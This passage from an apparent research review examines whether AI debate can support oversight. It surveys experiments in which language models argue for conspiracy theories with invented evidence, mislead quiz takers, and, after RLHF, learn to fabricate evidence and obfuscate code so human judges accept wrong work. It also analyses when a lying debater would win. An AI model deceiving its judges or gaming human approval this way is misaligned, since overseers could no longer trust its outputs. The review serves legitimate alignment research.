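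Limited evidence suggests that debate works better when the debaters are more skilful. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The New York University researchers saw a similar trend, with judges 84% accurate when people debated and 78% when GPT-4 did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both experiments used stories hidden from the judges, so greater skill mostly meant finding better quotations. On questions without such a text, greater skill might help a dishonest debater more than an honest one.

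## What experiments on persuasion toward falsehood test, and what they leave untested

In research on AI persuasion, one AI system usually talks to one person, with no opponent to object and little chance for the person to check its statements. Researchers then measure how far the person's opinion moves. Some of these experiments have the AI argue for false conclusions as well as true ones. They test the persuasion advantage, the claim that a lone speaker convinces a listener more easily of a truth than of a falsehood, and have mostly found little sign of it. This isn't good evidence against debate, because debate depends on what happens after someone objects, which experiments without an opponent don't test.

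### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran the most direct comparison. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who began between 25 and 75 took part. A language model then argued for or against the theory in a short text conversation. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

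| Model | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Average fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The newer models in the last three rows moved people further, but the more effective direction varied by model.

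The table omits GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories. When instructed to argue for them, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. This is encouraging about how OpenAI trained that model, but it isn't evidence that people can resist lies, because the participants heard very few.

People also changed their minds in different ways, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. The false case made many people slightly more inclined to believe it, while the true case led a smaller number to give up the theory almost entirely. A debate judge gives a verdict instead of a rating, so equal average shifts could still produce unequal numbers of wrong verdicts.

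People were also more careful about what they would repeat. In the experiment with the newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would publish a post supporting a theory fell by about 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. It rose by only four to nine points after they heard the case for it from Claude, Gemini or Grok, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputations when they share something that may be false. A judge who had to answer for a wrong verdict might be similarly cautious, but this would need testing.

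### Misleading people with true statements

The third row of the table shows that lying helped the false side. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell by about two-thirds. Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. But even when it promoted the theory, it was only 64% as effective as before. Its arguments against conspiracy theories lost little or no effectiveness under the same rule.

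Accurate statements could still mislead. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations raised belief by about 11 points. The model could select suspicious-looking facts and leave out the context that explained them.

An argument that misleads by leaving out context is harder for an honest debater to answer than an outright lie. It may contain no false statement to point to, so the honest debater has to supply the missing context and show why it matters. As in Kovařík and Carey's model, that may take more turns than the debate allows.

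### Paid persuaders and quiz answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured decisions instead of beliefs. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful, and the rules banned web searches.

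| Persuader | Quiz takers' accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time.

People chose Claude's answer 82% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. Much of this gap comes from what they knew beforehand, since people working alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15 when it argued for a falsehood.

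Accuracy could rise by only 30 points but fall by 70, so odds are a better measure of persuasion here than points. Alone, people were right about 2.4 times for every time they were wrong. When Claude argued for the right answer, this ratio roughly doubled to 4.7, and when it argued for a wrong one, the ratio roughly halved to 1.2. Human persuaders raised the odds of a right answer by a factor of 1.5 when arguing for it and lowered them by a factor of 1.4 when arguing for a wrong one. By this measure, truth had almost no persuasion advantage. In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3 and a different mix of questions, the false side did somewhat better, lowering the odds by a factor of 2.2, while the true side raised them by a factor of 1.7.

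Supervisors want to use debate on questions they have little idea how to answer. Suppose a judge starts at 50%, and Claude's arguments change the odds by the same factors as in the quiz. The judge would be right about 67% of the time when Claude argued for the truth and 34% when it argued for a falsehood. If Claude argued for each equally often, the judge would do no better than guessing.

The quiz takers became more suspicious. Their agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but their agreement with its right answers didn't fall significantly. After a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, their overall agreement with Claude dropped from 73% to 61%. The quiz takers' own knowledge partly replaced the missing opponent by exposing one lie and making the next less believable, which can happen only when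 listeners know some of the answers.

### Persuasiveness that rises as accuracy falls

Another set of experiments tests whether an AI becomes less accurate as it becomes more persuasive. These experiments measure the accuracy of the statements the AI makes when arguing for political opinions. Because these opinions have no agreed right answers, the experiments can't compare true conclusions with false ones.

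Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. But the instruction to use facts and evidence made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

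This does not show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. One model told to use fabricated information made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the total number of claims mattered, and after accounting for it there was no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten with other instructions. If we take the figures as ten and 25, its accurate claims nearly doubled, from about eight to about 15, while its inaccurate claims rose from about two to about ten.

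Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found the same pattern when they compared AI with skilled people. Their human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours each, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. But each debater, like the AI, argued alone to a member of the public, with no opponent.

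The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its checkable claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

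Listeners were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A lone speaker therefore loses little by being wrong, and training that rewards persuasion does nothing to preserve accuracy.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline matters for politics, but it wouldn't help a debate judge, whose verdict becomes a training signal as soon as the debate ends.

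### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that an unopposed model can learn to mislead people when it trains on rewards based on human judgment. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The models, which were small even for 2024, answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs, and nobody told them to mislead anyone.

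People then had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Training made them much more likely to accept wrong work:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model based on human ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
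| Reading, with a reward model based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. On the reading questions, they learned to invent more convincing evidence and to defend wrong answers more consistently. On the programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied on running a few tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed all of these tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it misled people far less often.

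Many of these mistakes would have been easy to refute. The programming problems came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as wrong if it failed any of them. A critic who knew which test a program failed could have given the judge that test's input, and the judge could have run the program and seen the wrong result. In the reading task, a critic could have pointed out that an invented quotation was not in the passage. People accepted the wrong answers because they didn't find these objections in the time they had.

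### What an opponent would change

These experiments measure belief before anyone objects, so a missing or reversed persuasion advantage doesn't disprove the refutation advantage. One can appear without the other even with the same debater model and topics. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after debates but not after hearing a single adviser.

The conspiracy experiments also included something close to a refuter. After people had heard the case for a theory, a fresh copy of GPT-4o read the conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the final experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and they kept their new beliefs. So an honest critic could undo the effect of the false case without undoing the effect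 of the true one.

But conditions were much easier for this critic than they would be in a debate. Before the critic spoke, people who had heard the false case read a notice saying that the AI might have used fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. The critic could also read that AI's secret instructions, and the AI had no chance to reply. The experiment didn't include a dishonest critic attacking the true case, so it can't show how well true claims survive false objections. A better test would drop the notice, let the first AI reply, and have both honest and dishonest critics attack true and false cases.

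Persuasion experiments still matter for debate, because some lies will go unanswered. Suppose a judge accepts a share *a* of unanswered lies and a share *r* of answered ones. If the opponent leaves a share *u* of lies unanswered, the liar wins (1 − *u*)*r* + *ua* of the time. In the next table, *r* is an assumed 10%, and *a* is either 45%, Claude's rate in the quiz, or 70%, the rate for one of the trained models in the reading task.

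| Share of lies the opponent fails to answer | Liar's win rate if the judge accepts 45% of unanswered lies | Liar's win rate if the judge accepts 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 22% |
| 80% | 38% | 58% |

Making the liar more persuasive changes little if the opponent answers most lies, but it can make lying the winning strategy if the opponent misses most of them. The opponent misses most lies when the argument is obfuscated, and also at the start of training if the model has not yet learned to find lies.

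Acceptance rates in debate could be lower or higher than these. An opponent who can't find the flaw can still argue for the right answer, which would probably lower the rate. But debaters trained over millions of games with the same judge could become far more persuasive than Claude was in a quiz.

The last speaker in a debate is also unopposed, so persuasion experiments may give a rough idea of how well a new lie would work in the final turn. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had their debaters speak simultaneously, partly because earlier debates had shown that a judge can favour whoever speaks second.

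An opponent might also make it risky to overwhelm the judge with information. If a fifth of an AI's 37 claims were false, its opponent could attack any of about seven, and under the original debate rules refuting one could be enough to win. But the liar could reply that the claim was a minor detail, and the opponent would need space to show that it mattered. Limits on length remove much of this problem. The 2026 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that they also remove most of AI systems' persuasive advantage over skilled people.

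### Two sides without a full contest

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) reports an experiment in which one copy of a model explained the right answer to a question, another defended a wrong one, and a third judged between them. Neither side could reply to the other. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to catch models that repeat common misconceptions. Agarwal and Khanna ran the experiment with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and limited each statement to between 30 and 300 words.

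The error measure gave more weight to wrong verdicts that the judge was confident about. Suppose a judge answers ten questions, getting two wrong with a confidence of 0.9 each and eight right with a confidence of 0.5 each. Its ordinary error rate is 20%, but its weighted rate is 1.8 / (1.8 + 4.0), or 31%. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when the statements could be 90 to 120 words long. For some judges, it rose again with longer statements.

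Agarwal and Khanna conclude that a persuasive falsehood can override a correct answer. However, they told the truthful side to be neutral and concise, and the false side to be forceful and show no doubt. A judge who preferred the false answer may have preferred it only for its confidence. Swapping the two styles, or giving both sides the same one, would separate the effect of style from the effect of truth.

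The truthful side also couldn't respond to the false side. In one example, the false side says sharks can't get cancer because they have a unique immune system. In a debate, the truthful side could reply by describing a shark that had a tumour. The experiment shows that some model judges can't reliably choose between two opposing statements, but it doesn't test refutation.

The debates on subjective questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) did allow replies, and models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. If this holds for factual questions, it would help honest debaters, since a liar has to argue against its own belief.

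The conspiracy experiments give some reason to doubt that debaters generally have an advantage when they argue for the truth. Claude, Gemini and Grok probably didn't believe most of the theories they promoted, yet on average they were about as effective arguing for the theories as against them. Any advantage could also come from earlier training in honesty, which may explain GPT-5.2's reluctance to promote conspiracy theories. Training a debater only to win could remove that reluctance. A useful experiment would measure the advantage on questions with known answers, before and after such training.

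### Which experiments test which claims

In the following table, "tested" means that an experiment measured a claim directly, at least for its own questions and participants. "Partly" means that it measured something relevant but left out an important element. For example, Wen and colleagues trained their models, but not to debate, so their experiment doesn't test whether debate training leads models to argue honestly.

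No experiment can fully test for an honest equilibrium, so "partly" in that column means that people, a program or a training process searched for lies that would win. The evidence on efficient honest strategies is the thinnest. It comes from the physics debates at OpenAI.

| Design | Persuasion advantage | Refutation advantage | Honest equilibrium | Efficient honest strategy | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
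| Lone speaker arguing for true or false answers (Costello and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | Tested | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Correction after a lone speaker (Costello and colleagues) | Untouched | Partly | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Lone speaker arguing about political opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025; Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Partly | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
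| Single model trained for human approval (Wen and colleagues) | Partly | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Opposing statements without replies (Agarwal and Khanna) | Partly | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Debates for and against a model's own view (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*) | Partly | Partly | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Two-sided debates with assigned answers | Tested, if they include consultancy | Tested | Partly, in the digit game | Untouched | Untouched |
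| Physics debates between people | Untouched | Partly | Partly | Partly | Untouched |
| Training models to debate | Partly, if it includes consultancy | Partly | Partly | Untouched | Partly |
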